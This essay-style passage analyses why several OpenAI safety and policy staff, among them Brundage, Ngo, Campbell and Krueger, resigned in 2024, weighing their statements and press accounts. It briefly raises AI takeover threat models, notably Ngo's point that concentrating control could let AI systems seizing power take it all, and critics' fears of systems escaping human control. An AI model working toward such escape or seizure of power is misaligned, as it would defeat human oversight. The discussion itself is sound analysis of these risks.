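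### Whose concerns she shared

Krueger wrote that she shared "their" concerns, meaning Leike's and Sutskever's, but only Leike had stated any. She was most likely referring to his thread and included Sutskever because the two men had led the same team and resigned together. Readers following the news on 22 May would have understood her that way.

She may also have known more than the public did. Sutskever had taken part in firing Altman six months earlier, so his colleagues almost certainly suspected that he had worries about the company. Krueger might have heard about them from him or from others.

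Sutskever's farewell is weak evidence that his worries had gone. Lukas Gloor, a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz, thought Sutskever had either praised the company because of pressure or a wish to be agreeable to former colleagues, or was not particularly worried and left mainly for the new project. According to Piper, OpenAI's release did not cover Sutskever's non-disparagement clause. That might explain why he would avoid criticising the company, but he did not have to predict that it would succeed. Both readings remain possible, and Krueger's reference to "their" concerns does not settle the matter, because she did not say what she thought his concerns were.

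Business Insider wrote that Krueger was "echoing the concerns of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike", but the only criticisms it reported were Leike's. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) had been more careful the week before, setting Leike's criticism beside Sutskever's stated confidence.

Krueger's concerns overlap with Leike's. Both objected to how OpenAI was run, and the "societal impact" on his list covers much of what she wrote about inequality and rights. OpenAI could have met a good part of Leike's complaint by giving his team the computing power it had promised, but that would not have addressed Krueger's call for records, rules that the company enforced and people who answered for their decisions.

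### Who "we" are

Krueger's "We need to do more" does not accuse anyone, and the "we" could be OpenAI, the AI industry or everyone who works on AI policy. Readers disagreed about which was meant. Dupré (2024), in *Another OpenAI Researcher Quits, Issuing Cryptic Warning*, read her thread as a comment on the lack of oversight within the AI industry. *OpenAI fallout* treats it as a criticism of OpenAI and concludes that the company's "responsibility issues extend well beyond superalignment". Mowshowitz also thought that OpenAI's new exit rules had freed Krueger to speak, although she was apparently never under the old agreement.

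He was probably right about the target. Krueger wrote of "the care with which we use our own technology", and she had worked with OpenAI's technology. The phrase could also refer to AI developers in general, but it doesn't easily fit researchers or campaigners who have no models of their own.

Her choice of pronoun still affects the force of her criticism. Kokotajlo wrote as someone already outside the company, saying he had lost confidence that "it" would behave responsibly. Krueger included herself among the people who had not done enough, which is generous to her colleagues and perhaps fair, since policy was her job. Including herself also makes the criticism easy for OpenAI to accept, and Altman had told Leike almost the same thing a few days before.

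She departs from him in her list. Altman and Brockman had also promised "an enormous amount of foundational work", but their examples were mostly technical, such as finding ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Krueger's "foundational things" were mostly about how the company governed itself. Whether or not she was answering them, OpenAI could have done all the research they described without improving its accountability.

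### Division among critics

Krueger's warning about division draws on an old dispute among AI's critics. Some focus on harm that is already happening, such as discrimination, lost work and pollution, and they have often dismissed longer-term fears as science fiction. Others worry that much more capable systems could escape human control, and have often treated present harms as minor by comparison. A company that faces both groups can use each one's arguments against the other, or satisfy the group whose demands are easier to meet and claim to have listened.

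Krueger seems to be answering these dismissals with her three adjectives. People call concerns about present harms "narrow" and concerns about future ones "speculative". "Disconnected" would mean that the two have nothing to do with each other, which she also denied when she wrote that the concerns affect who gets to chart the future. She seems to reason that the same people, using the same procedures, will make decisions about both. If a company keeps poor records of how it approved a chatbot, there is little reason to expect better ones for a system that could do far more damage.

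Krueger accused "tech companies in general" of setting dissenters against one another, but gave no example of OpenAI doing so. Platformer compared the dissent at OpenAI to similar episodes at other large technology companies, but a history of internal dissent does not show that managers divided the dissenters.

Critics of a company often divide without its encouragement, so Krueger's advice is useful whoever starts the argument. When Leike resigned, one commenter, Colin Fraser, wrote that OpenAI did invest in preventing abuse and harmful output but lacked the resources for research into "ill-defined science fiction scenarios". Fraser was no admirer of OpenAI, but he dismissed the work of Leike's team in the same terms Krueger objected to.

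Critics who agree in public would still have to choose how to divide resources. Money and staff time spent on research into controlling future systems can't also go to reducing a model's effects on jobs or privacy. The procedural items on Krueger's list mostly avoid this conflict, because better records and clearer responsibility help people worried about either kind of harm.

In 2025, Krueger and other former employees joined a court brief that accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots and signed an open letter about its restructuring, Fortune reported. Both fit her interest in accountability, but they were joint statements about the company's plans, not her own account of why she resigned.

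## Miles Brundage: opportunity cost and independence

On 23 October 2024 Miles Brundage, who had been Krueger's manager, announced that he was leaving too. His Substack essay, written as answers to questions he expected, is the longest explanation any of the five gave. Brundage called advising OpenAI's executives and board on AGI "essentially my dream job", but he was leaving because he wanted to influence AI from outside the industry. He gave three reasons for that choice and, unlike Kokotajlo, did not say he had lost confidence in anyone.

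### The three reasons

Brundage's first reason was opportunity cost, the value of the work he gave up by staying at OpenAI, which he said had "become very high". He had no time for several research topics he thought important, and he expected some of that research to have more effect if he did it outside the industry. OpenAI had also become so prominent, and its output was reviewed from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about.

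He also wanted to be less biased, and to look less biased. It is hard to be impartial about a company while working closely with its people every day, and he was sure that some bias had got into his analysis despite his efforts. He thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake, so even an impartial OpenAI employee would have struggled to persuade them. He wanted the debate to include more people with no ties to the industry.

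Finally, he felt he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and the board "a fair amount" about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. He thought he could do more to improve the rest of the world's readiness from outside the company.

Brundage did not say what the gaps were or how his audience had responded. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a newsletter article about the resignation, quotes an X user who concluded that OpenAI's leaders had not been listening, since Brundage would surely have had new things to tell them. That is plausible, but Brundage may instead have made his main points, seen the company accept some of them, and decided that repeating the rest would achieve little.

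Brundage found it hard to say which of the three reasons was most important. He wrote that they were related and that each "played some role in my decision". Presenting one of them as the reason he left therefore goes beyond what he wrote.

OpenAI could not have removed most of these reasons by treating him better. It could have given him more time for research and looser publishing rules, but it could not have made him independent of the company while employing him. On their face, his reasons are mostly pull reasons, about what he could do better elsewhere. The limits on publishing are a push reason, and if OpenAI had not followed his advice, there was another push reason behind the third.

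### Inside and outside the company

An argument from opportunity cost compares two uses of a person's time, so someone can make it without complaining about their current job. At OpenAI, Brundage could advise decision-makers and influence how the company released its models. He thought the company's culture mattered a lot, because regulation left many decisions about advanced AI to the people building it. He also saw new systems early, although he did not think there was a large gap between what AI companies had and what the public could use.

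Outside OpenAI, he planned to combine research with advocacy. He listed six subjects: measuring and forecasting AI progress, regulating the most advanced systems, the economic effects of AI, speeding up its beneficial uses, compute governance, and "AI grand strategy". He used the last term for the overall plan for making sure AI benefits everyone, including whether countries could agree on a treaty and how fast development should go. Some of this work was more advocacy than research. For example, he wanted Congress to properly fund the US AI Safety Institute and the office that oversees exports of advanced chips.

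Brundage wrote that he had already published on all six subjects before or during his time at OpenAI, and that leaving would change his angle and how quickly he could share his findings. He thought he could write about these subjects more freely and quickly elsewhere, though OpenAI had not kept him away from them altogether.

In his farewell message to colleagues, which Obsolete reproduces, Brundage described working at OpenAI as "an incredibly high impact opportunity, now more than ever". His argument for leaving therefore holds only if the value of working outside OpenAI had risen even faster.

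In the essay, Brundage described a change of mind that probably connects his first reason for leaving, opportunity cost, to his second, independence. A few years earlier, he had argued that forecasting AI progress was not necessarily the best use of people's time, because many of the right policies did not depend on exactly when a capability arrived. He had since concluded that most policymakers would not act unless they thought the situation was urgent. Someone had to persuade them, and his job made that harder because people often dismissed such warnings as hype when they came from industry.

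OpenAI had also changed since Brundage arrived in 2018. It had about 770 employees at the time of the board crisis and 1,700 a year later, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Obsolete also looked up everyone credited on four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020. Of the 29 who had worked at OpenAI when the papers came out, five were still there, though the newsletter acknowledged that five years is a very long time at a start-up. Brundage did not mention losing collaborators, but their absence would have made staying less attractive to a researcher who often wrote with colleagues.

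Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage's job had narrowed. He had once worked on safety testing methods and current questions of national and international governance. By the end he dealt only with the arrival of AGI, while OpenAI had hired experienced political figures to run other parts of its policy work. Brundage, however, thanked his managers for trusting him with "increasing responsibility". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a senior adviser can be closer to the top of a company while controlling less of its work.

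Brundage wrote that he had been worried when OpenAI created its profit-making arm in 2019, because the company's non-profit status was part of what had attracted him. He accepted the idea after looking at the measures meant to protect the mission and finding that many colleagues had raised the same concern. By October 2024 there were reports that OpenAI wanted to restructure as a for-profit public benefit corporation, and Obsolete suspected that this affected the timing of his exit. He did not mention the plan in his essay. His earlier worry shows that he cared about the company's structure, but not that the new plan made him leave.

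### Limits on publishing

Brundage treated publication review as part of his opportunity cost. He had not always agreed with OpenAI's approach, but he thought it reasonable for companies to restrict what their staff publish, and he had helped write the rules. "For me", he wrote, the constraints had "become too much", which is a milder claim than saying they were unfair.

Brundage gave no example of a paper that OpenAI had blocked, delayed or changed. He also did not say whether the company had tightened its rules or whether the same rules had become more of a burden as it became famous. When he said that OpenAI's output faced review "from so many different angles", he may have meant review by departments inside the company, by outside critics, or by both.

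Journalists made the complaint sound stronger. Meyer reported that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what Brundage could say in his research, and Obsolete concluded that the company was "policing his publications too harshly". Both recalled that Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a paper that he considered too critical of the company. The episode suggests that the chief executive disliked unfavourable research, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI reviewed Brundage's work because Toner was a director, not a staff researcher.

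Other insiders give better support for Brundage's complaint. Kokotajlo had said in August that staff felt a chilling effect when they tried to publish on AI's risks. In a later WIRED investigation, which Futurism's *Closed Book* summarises, an economist who had worked with OpenAI alleged that it increasingly published research that glorified its technology. The allegation is hard to weigh because the economist was anonymous, but economic research had been part of Brundage's group. His complaint is the mildest of the three and arguably the most credible, since he had helped write the rules and had good reason to defend them.

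Brundage thanked 29 people for commenting on drafts of the essay, including Altman and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. He did not say what either man suggested. He disclosed that OpenAI had offered his next project funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and had assured him that it would not review the results before publication. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

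Brundage had reasons to be polite, since he knew the chief executive would read the essay and he might soon need the company's help. The essay could still be entirely sincere, but its lack of criticism would be stronger evidence that he was content if he had owed OpenAI nothing and had shown nobody there the draft. OpenAI was happy with his explanation, and a spokesperson told Meyer that independent research would let Brundage "have an impact on a wider scale".

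### "Neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready"

Brundage also wrote in the essay, separately from his reasons for leaving, that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI) was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. By readiness he meant the ability to develop, release and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and to people's benefit. He disliked treating AGI as a single threshold, and his team had been working on a framework that divided AI progress into levels.

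He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. That is believable, given that Altman commented on a draft and the sentence stayed in. Brundage also distinguished between being ready now and being on track to be ready in time, so a company that has not yet built AGI can admit that it isn't ready without admitting that it is off track.

Kokotajlo had told his team almost the same thing in April, when he wrote that neither the world nor OpenAI was ready. He had also concluded that OpenAI would not behave responsibly when it mattered. Brundage, by contrast, thought the outcome still depended on how the company's safety culture developed, what governments required of it and how difficult the technical problems turned out to be. He regarded recent appointments to OpenAI's board as steps in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep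 him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

Brundage and Kokotajlo had also reacted differently to the board crisis. Kokotajlo said the removal of safety-minded directors settled his decision to leave, whereas Brundage, according to Obsolete, was among the first to sign the employees' letter calling for Altman's return. More than 700 of the 770 staff eventually signed, and at least one of them later had second thoughts, so a signature is weak evidence of what a person believed a year later.

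Brundage did not list the lack of readiness as a reason for leaving, but it still matters to the reasons he gave. If governments had already known how to manage advanced AI, he would have had much less to do outside OpenAI, and the opportunity cost of staying would have been low.

Brundage still advised most people who could work at OpenAI to do so, which suggests he did not think the company was beyond repair. He thought it was one of the most effective things they could do, particularly if they worked on safety or security, or pushed for more care while working in product development. He made an exception for some kinds of policy research, his own field, which he thought people could do better elsewhere, so his advice is consistent with his decision to leave.

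Brundage's message to colleagues was a little more pointed than the essay. Some had told him they were sad to lose someone willing to raise concerns. He replied that the consequences of speaking up are usually milder than people expect, that they had an obligation to do it, and that OpenAI would not make the right decisions "if we succumb to groupthink". He also warned that the company had limited time to improve its culture and procedures. He would have had less reason to write this if many colleagues were already speaking up, though a contented employee could have written it too.

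### The break-up of the AGI Readiness team

Brundage announced the end of his team in both the essay and the message, without using a word like "disband". The Economic Research team, led by Pamela Mishkin and "until recently" part of AGI Readiness, would move under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. OpenAI would spread the rest of AGI Readiness across other teams. Brundage was working with Josh Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was setting up.

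Meyer suggested that the break-up might have contributed to the resignation. He wrote that early employees of fast-growing technology companies often lose parts of their jobs to more senior people hired later. He speculated that losing the economists to Chatterji was "a final straw" for Brundage after other policy work had gone to Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, two of OpenAI's political hires. He acknowledged that Brundage had not mentioned this in the essay, and Brundage did not immediately respond to his questions.

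The words "until recently" give the theory some support, because they imply that the economists had left Brundage's group before he announced his exit. But he wrote that the remaining staff "will be distributed", so the break-up was not yet complete. Its completion cannot have caused his decision, though he could have known for some time that it was coming.

It is at least as likely that his resignation led to the team's break-up. The team existed largely because of Brundage's role advising OpenAI's leaders, and the company may have found it easier to reassign the staff than to replace him. The orderly transfer of projects is consistent with this, but also with managers deciding to close the team first and Brundage agreeing to help.

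A third possibility is that Brundage's departure and the disbanding of his team had a common cause. OpenAI was growing quickly and reorganising its policy work under new executives, which could have made the team look redundant to the company and the job less worthwhile to Brundage.

Brundage did not say when he told his managers he was leaving or when the company decided to break up the team, and those dates would do much to settle the question. He also did not say who made that decision or whether he agreed with it. His text shows only that the two events happened together and that he helped with the handover. When Campbell left a month later, she mentioned both his departure and the loss of the team, but not which came first in the company's planning.

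### His criticism of OpenAI in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI published a post called "How we think about safety and alignment". *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage objected on X to the post's account of GPT-2, a language model announced in February 2019. OpenAI had at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse, then released it in stages over several months. The post presented this as excessive caution from a time when the company expected AGI to arrive in one sudden leap.

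Brundage, who had been closely involved in the GPT-2 decision, said that none of the caution depended on believing in a sudden leap in AI. He said OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, the same approach the company now claimed to favour. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its care.

Brundage was more worried about what the revised history implied. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which people who raised concerns were alarmists and the company would act only on "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". He also praised most of the post, so he was not rejecting OpenAI's approach to safety as a whole.

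These comments are much sharper than anything in the essay, where he was "excited" to see OpenAI invest more in its safety culture. He may have had such doubts in October and kept them to himself. But the post he was criticising appeared more than four months after he left, so he may have been reacting to something new that he disliked. The post also concerned a decision he had taken part in, so he had his own work to defend.

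The episode fits Brundage's wish for independence. He wrote that if he were still working at OpenAI, he would be asking why the company had written the post that way. Because he had left, he could ask this publicly instead of only raising it with managers. He did not revise his account of why he had resigned. Some time before he announced his new organisation, his personal website still directed visitors to the October essay for his reasons.

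### AVERI

After leaving, he researched the subjects he had listed. In July 2025 he and 26 co-authors published *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which examines how countries could check whether others are keeping to an AI agreement. In the essay he had described the central difficulty, which is proving compliance without revealing sensitive information. He also advises Epoch AI, a group that measures trends in AI, and the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, according to IFP's *Miles Brundage*.

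His main project is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that he co-founded in 2025 and launched on 15 January 2026. It promotes independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. In such an audit, outside experts would use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against set standards. AVERI aims to work out what good audits require and to give companies reasons to commission them. It plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become an auditing firm.

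A paper by Brundage and more than 30 co-authors, published with the launch, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that AI companies already arrange. The highest would be reliable enough for countries to base a treaty on. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Brundage expected insurers, investors and business customers to demand audits even if governments did not.

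The project follows closely from Brundage's argument in the October essay that companies have a motive to cut corners on safety because they cannot verify what their rivals are doing and assume the worst. He said this was not a comment specifically about OpenAI. Audits are meant to solve the verification problem by letting each company prove that it is keeping to the rules. Brundage had proposed them in a paper before he left OpenAI, so he did not invent the idea to justify his exit.

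Brundage told Kahn he had learned at OpenAI that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" and that nobody forces them to work with outside experts. He had made a similar observation in 2024, when he wrote that people at the companies, not regulators, made most of the decisions. At the time he used it to explain why careful people should join OpenAI and look after its culture. By 2026 he had shifted his emphasis and was using it to argue that outsiders should check the companies' work, though the two arguments are compatible.

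AVERI is narrower than the plan in the essay. Brundage had complained of having no time for various topics, then spent most of his time on one, but he had written that he would probably concentrate on one or two after a few months of exploration. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argued that people who see AI as an ordinary technology and people who fear it could kill everyone should both support audits. The essay expresses the same wish for common ground, as does Krueger's thread, which warns against division among critics.

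The institute's finances are a practical test of his second reason, independence. By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to pay for 14 staff and two years of work. Brundage wrote that no donor provided a majority of the money, and his list of funders includes no major AI developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two other companies had offered free use of their models. According to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave that month, AVERI accepts free use of models but takes no cash from the developers. If that is right, he turned down money, the part of OpenAI's 2024 offer of help that would have most compromised his independence.

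Brundage still has some conflicts of interest. One of AVERI's donors is the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI and writes standards that auditors could check, so it could profit if audits became common. Others are current and former employees of AI companies, though not executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and wanted more accountability. The remark suggests a lower opinion of the industry than he expressed in the essay, but he did not say which companies he had in mind. In the essay's passage on independence, he did not mention whether he would keep any stake in OpenAI.

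In April 2026, Brundage discussed his departure again in the Lawfare podcast episode *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). The episode's description says that he left OpenAI "to build an independent nonprofit", but in October 2024 he wrote that he had not decided whether to start an organisation or join one. Auditing was only part of one of the six subjects he listed then. On the podcast, he also criticised weaknesses in California's and New York's new AI laws and argued that auditors should examine whole companies, not just individual models.

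## Richard Ngo: unanswered questions and trust in the leadership

Richard Ngo announced his resignation on 13 November 2024, three weeks after his manager, Brundage, announced his. He posted a farewell message on OpenAI's internal Slack and shared it on X the same day. He wrote that there was "no single main driver of my decision". In the message, he made a complaint about OpenAI and also expressed doubts about how much anyone there could do to make AGI safe.

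### The message to colleagues

In the most critical sentence of the extracts that Data Center Dynamics printed, Ngo said he still had "a lot of unanswered questions" about the previous twelve months, and that these had made it harder for him to trust that his work at OpenAI "would benefit the world long-term".

Ngo accused nobody in the sentence. He doubted that his own work would do good, and he said he didn't have answers to his questions, without claiming that those answers would be damning. He could have been politely calling OpenAI's leaders dishonest, or honestly reporting that he did not know what to think of them.

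In a Manifold podcast interview released in December 2025 or later, Ngo told the physicist Steve Hsu that Altman, who wanted a futurist inside the company, had recruited him with a Facebook message, and that the two met fairly regularly. A futurist's forecasts help only if the people who hear them use them well, so doubting Altman would also have given Ngo reason to doubt the point of his job.

Ngo's next complaint was about the mission itself, which he described as making AGI "go well". The "making AGI" part seemed well on track to him, but he and others had gradually realised how much harder it was to contribute to the "go well" part "in a robustly positive way", especially in preventing existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival.

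Ngo did not define "robustly positive", but he presumably meant work that would still help if some of the assumptions behind it turned out to be wrong. An example he gave Hsu fits this reading. People who worry about AI often talk to outsiders about terrorists using it to build biological weapons, because that danger is easy to understand. The obvious defence is to put the technology under the control of a few trusted people. But if the real danger is that AI systems seize power, that defence puts all the power in one place, where they could take it.

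Ngo described a similar pattern among the AI companies, in which each new company that set out to build AGI took the idea more seriously than the one before and claimed to care more about safety. He thought the claim was true by many measures, since OpenAI put more effort into safety per employee than DeepMind did, and Anthropic put in more than OpenAI. But taking AGI seriously also made each company better at bringing it closer, which he called "a rough trap". He did not tell Hsu that he had resigned because of this, but a safety researcher who believed it would find it hard to be sure that joining or staying at such a company did more good than harm.

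More honest leaders would not have solved this problem. It is also only part of a reason to leave, because quitting helps a researcher only if useful work is easier to do elsewhere. Ngo apparently thought it was. Transformer reported that he planned to do "mostly-independent" research on AI governance and alignment and was not immediately looking for another job.

Ngo had left a laboratory for freer work at least once before, without a scandal prompting him. He decided to leave his job as a research engineer at DeepMind before he had an offer from OpenAI, and then spent a year at Cambridge on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning. By his own account, the field hardly existed and the work mostly meant "poking around at things I found interesting".

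In the message, Ngo also warned that the scale of what AGI might do can amplify people's "biases, rationalizations, and tribalism". He did not say which people he meant. The warning could apply to executives who convince themselves that their company has to win, and equally to safety researchers who come to see those executives as the enemy. He probably meant to include himself. He told Hsu that people in the field often ask what holding a belief about AGI would imply about them, and that much of the change in his own thinking had come from trying to stop doing this.

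Like Brundage, Ngo was friendly to the people he was leaving. He said he had "really enjoyed" his time at OpenAI "despite all the ups and downs". He expected the stakes to keep rising and hoped that his colleagues would handle them with integrity, thoughtfulness and "clarity around when and how decisions actually serve the mission". The word "actually" suggests that people at OpenAI sometimes justified decisions by the mission when those decisions did little for it, though he gave no example.

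### The events of the last twelve months

Ngo did not list the events he had in mind, but the date of his message strongly suggests that they include the board crisis. OpenAI's board removed Altman on 17 November 2023, according to CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023). Ngo wrote four days before the first anniversary, so his "last twelve months" begin almost exactly with Altman's removal.

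Staff also never received an official account of why the board had fired Altman. Another unanswered question was how much senior executives had known about the exit agreements.

Many other people left OpenAI in the same months. By late September 2024, according to Fortune (2024), three of OpenAI's original team of eleven remained, and one of them, Brockman, was on sabbatical. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, all left that month. Lilian Weng, the vice president for research and safety, announced her resignation the week before Ngo did. Altman was also moving the company further towards a for-profit structure, and OpenAI had just broken up the team that Ngo's manager had led.

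Any of these could have troubled Ngo, but the board crisis and the exit agreements fit his words best, because in both cases OpenAI's leaders knew things about past conduct that most staff did not. The departures fit less well because some of those who left started companies or joined rivals, which is common in a growing industry, and OpenAI's total staff rose sharply over the same period. The restructuring was still a plan, so it raised questions mainly about the future. Ngo did not say which questions he had asked the leaders or how they had replied.

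### Untrustworthy leaders and bad safety policies

Ngo explained himself more precisely in early 2025, during an online argument about other people's resignations. On 28 January, in *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris described what he called a scary scenario worth planning for. Commenters on the LessWrong post began to discuss whether safety researchers had been leaving AI companies in protest at poor safety policies, and two of them disagreed about how to read "Richard's message".

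Someone who had left OpenAI then replied in the first person. This was almost certainly Ngo, because the reply settles a dispute about what his message meant and mentions the reasons for "me leaving". Brundage's resignation had also come up, but the reply does not fit him because he had never given distrust of the leadership as a reason for leaving.

Ngo wrote that "OpenAI leadership being untrustworthy" had been "a significant factor" in his decision to leave. He saw this as different from OpenAI having bad safety policies, which he said had not been a significant factor.

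Ngo counts a measure as a safety policy if it directly reduces the danger from AI. His clearest example is security. A criminal or a foreign government could steal a poorly guarded model, and a company can reduce that risk by spending money and hiring specialists. He saw the non-disparagement agreements instead as a matter of how the company was run. Removing the clause from the exit papers makes no AI model safer, but the clause does reveal how executives treat people who might criticise them, and whether staff can believe what those executives say about it afterwards.

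A company could therefore have excellent or terrible security regardless of how openly and fairly it treats its staff. An employee who objected to a company pressing departing staff into secret promises would want an explanation, an independent inquiry or new leaders, and better security would not satisfy him.

Some cases fall on both sides of Ngo's line, such as Kokotajlo's complaint about the Bing test in India. Having a board to review new models is a safety policy, but whether OpenAI and Microsoft respected it depends on the people in charge. Ngo accepted that his line was partly a choice of words. He thought it would be very reasonable to call a ban on non-disparagement agreements a safety policy, and suggested it might count as one at a higher level, because it affects how well a company makes its other rules.

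Ngo really wished OpenAI would adopt a few specific measures, and the clearest was better security. But he wrote that if weak security had been his reason for leaving, he would have tried harder beforehand to find out what protections OpenAI had, and would have made specific objections inside the company. This evidence from his own behaviour is more persuasive than a statement about his feelings alone, though only he and his former colleagues know what he did.

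The test works less well for distrust. An employee who asks the security team how it stores a model can check the answer, but asking the chief executive whether he is honest wouldn't settle the question. Ngo could have pressed for a fuller account of the board crisis, and perhaps he did, but an unsatisfying reply would have left him with roughly the same questions he had when he wrote his message, and no way to answer them.

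He was also unsure what good safety policies would look like, and was sympathetic to the view that it is very hard to know at this stage which ones a company should have. He thought many of the policies he and other safety advocates had pushed for were mostly "kayfabe", a professional wrestling term for a performance that everyone involved treats as real. Such policies could be valuable as a sign that a company was serious, because adopting them required sacrifice, but they did little to reduce danger directly.

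This helps explain why trust mattered in his decision. If nobody yet knows the right rules, OpenAI will have to write its most important ones later, under pressure and probably in private, and much will depend on who is in charge. The leaders' character would matter less if experts already knew the right rules, because an outsider could then judge the company by whether it had adopted them. Ngo did not make this argument in his reply, but it follows from the two views he expressed there.

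His clarification changes the meaning of the November message. A reader in 2024 could have taken his "unanswered questions" for simple uncertainty, or for a hint that OpenAI was handling its models carelessly. He has since ruled out carelessness as a significant cause. He has also replaced the uncertainty with a judgement, since people do not usually call leaders untrustworthy while still waiting for an explanation. His stated reasons therefore include a push reason much more pointed than anything he told his colleagues.

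It was still one factor among several. A "significant" factor need not be decisive, so the reply is consistent with his earlier statement that he had no single main reason for leaving. He also did not withdraw what he had said about the "go well" half of the mission. The simpler explanation for the reply's firmer wording is that he had softened the point in a farewell to people he liked. But he wrote the reply more than ten weeks after resigning, so his opinion of OpenAI's leaders could have hardened by then, and he may have described his state of mind in November more firmly than he would have at the time.

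### His later criticism

In April 2025 Ngo took a public position on how OpenAI should be controlled when he and eleven other former staff, including Krueger, offered a court brief in Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of betraying its non-profit mission (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). OpenAI replied that its non-profit "isn't going anywhere" and that only the existing for-profit arm would change its legal form. The judge refused the brief because its factual claims did not help her with the legal questions before her.

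The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* attributes the charge of deception to the group. Goldman, however, traces the harshest words in the filing to a separate declaration by one signatory, Todor Markov, who called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to employees. Those words are not Ngo's, but his support for the brief shows that he objected to the restructuring. That objection fits the distinction he had drawn in January, because who controls OpenAI is a question about how the company is run, not about any particular safeguard.

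In the interview with Hsu, Ngo said Altman has "a very earnest mode and he has a Machiavellian mode", and is so good at both that people are surprised and sometimes shocked when he switches. Ngo thought it was hard to explain what had happened at OpenAI without understanding that the earnestness was real. He stressed that he was drawing on public events and not hinting at anything private. The remark is therefore weak evidence about Altman, even though Ngo used to meet him regularly. But it suggests that by "untrustworthy" Ngo may have meant that nobody can rely on Altman's word, even though he is sincere much of the time.

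Hsu, who had known Altman for years and had taken investment from him, defended him as a fairly straight talker. He argued that anyone who runs a large organisation has to be Machiavellian at times, even when pursuing entirely selfless goals. Ngo called this "somewhat true" and said he had struggled with what standard to apply. OpenAI's staff had argued about the same question when the non-disparagement agreements came to light. Some said such terms were reasonably normal for a hedge fund, and others answered that OpenAI was not trying to be a hedge fund.

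Ngo leaned towards judging Altman more strictly. He said that if the head of an AGI company believes he is trying to gain an extremely large amount of power, it is reasonable to hold him to a matching standard, perhaps the one applied to wartime generals or political leaders. The choice of standard depends largely on whether AGI is a realistic prospect. Ngo had spent years forecasting what AGI would do, so he could hardly regard talk of it as marketing. Someone who did could judge Altman as an ordinary chief executive and find the exit agreements aggressive but unremarkable.

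Ngo still works independently, and told Hsu that he would like to do so "ideally indefinitely". He researches theories of intelligence that treat a single mind as a group of smaller agents with different goals. He wants to avoid the subtle pressures of research institutions so that he can pursue ideas that are not yet fit to publish. But he said that he had enjoyed a lot of intellectual freedom at OpenAI, and unlike Brundage he did not complain about limits on publishing, so a lack of freedom is unlikely to have caused his resignation.

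## Rosie Campbell: a farewell message and sworn testimony

Rosie Campbell announced in late November 2024 that she was leaving OpenAI, about a month after Brundage, with whom she had worked closely. She posted a farewell on the company's Slack and then published it on Substack. On 7 May 2026, she explained her decision again, this time under oath, as a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

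### The message to colleagues

Campbell told her colleagues that the mission of ensuring safe and beneficial AGI had always driven her. After Brundage's exit and the end of the AGI Readiness team, she believed she could pursue it "more effectively externally". She was glad that OpenAI had supported what she called a "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research", but wrote that she was a little heartbroken that she couldn't see a place for herself to continue it there.

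Much of Campbell's explanation is a push reason, but a more ordinary one than Kokotajlo's or Ngo's. The team that did her kind of work was disappearing and a close colleague had already left, but she did not write that she distrusted anyone. OpenAI could largely have resolved this by keeping the team together under someone else, which was not true of Brundage's wish for independence.

Campbell said less about what attracted her to other work. She had no new job to announce, and planned to take a break and then talk to people about the gaps in AI safety and policy before committing to anything. The questions that interested her included how far testing AI models can go toward making AI safe, what people should do about possible AI sentience, and how storytelling could help the public understand the risks. She had worked on the first two subjects at OpenAI, which supports her claim that she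 left to keep doing the work.

Campbell also wrote that she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last ~year" and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. She acknowledged that change is inevitable as a company grows, and she didn't say which shifts she meant. Futurism noted that the timing matched the board crisis of November 2023. That period also covers the dispute over exit agreements and most of the well-known resignations.

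Futurism went further than Campbell had by reporting that she left because the changes troubled her and that Brundage's resignation led OpenAI to dissolve the team. Campbell mentioned his departure and the team's dissolution together without saying that one caused the other, and she described her unease and her reason for leaving in separate paragraphs. It is still reasonable to think her unease contributed to her decision, since she had little other reason to mention it in a resignation message.

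She finished with four pieces of advice, offered "at the risk of being presumptuous". The first was to remember that the mission is not simply to "build AGI", because there was still so much to do to ensure that it benefits humanity. Ngo had made a similar distinction about two weeks earlier, when he wrote that making AGI seemed on track but making it go well did not.

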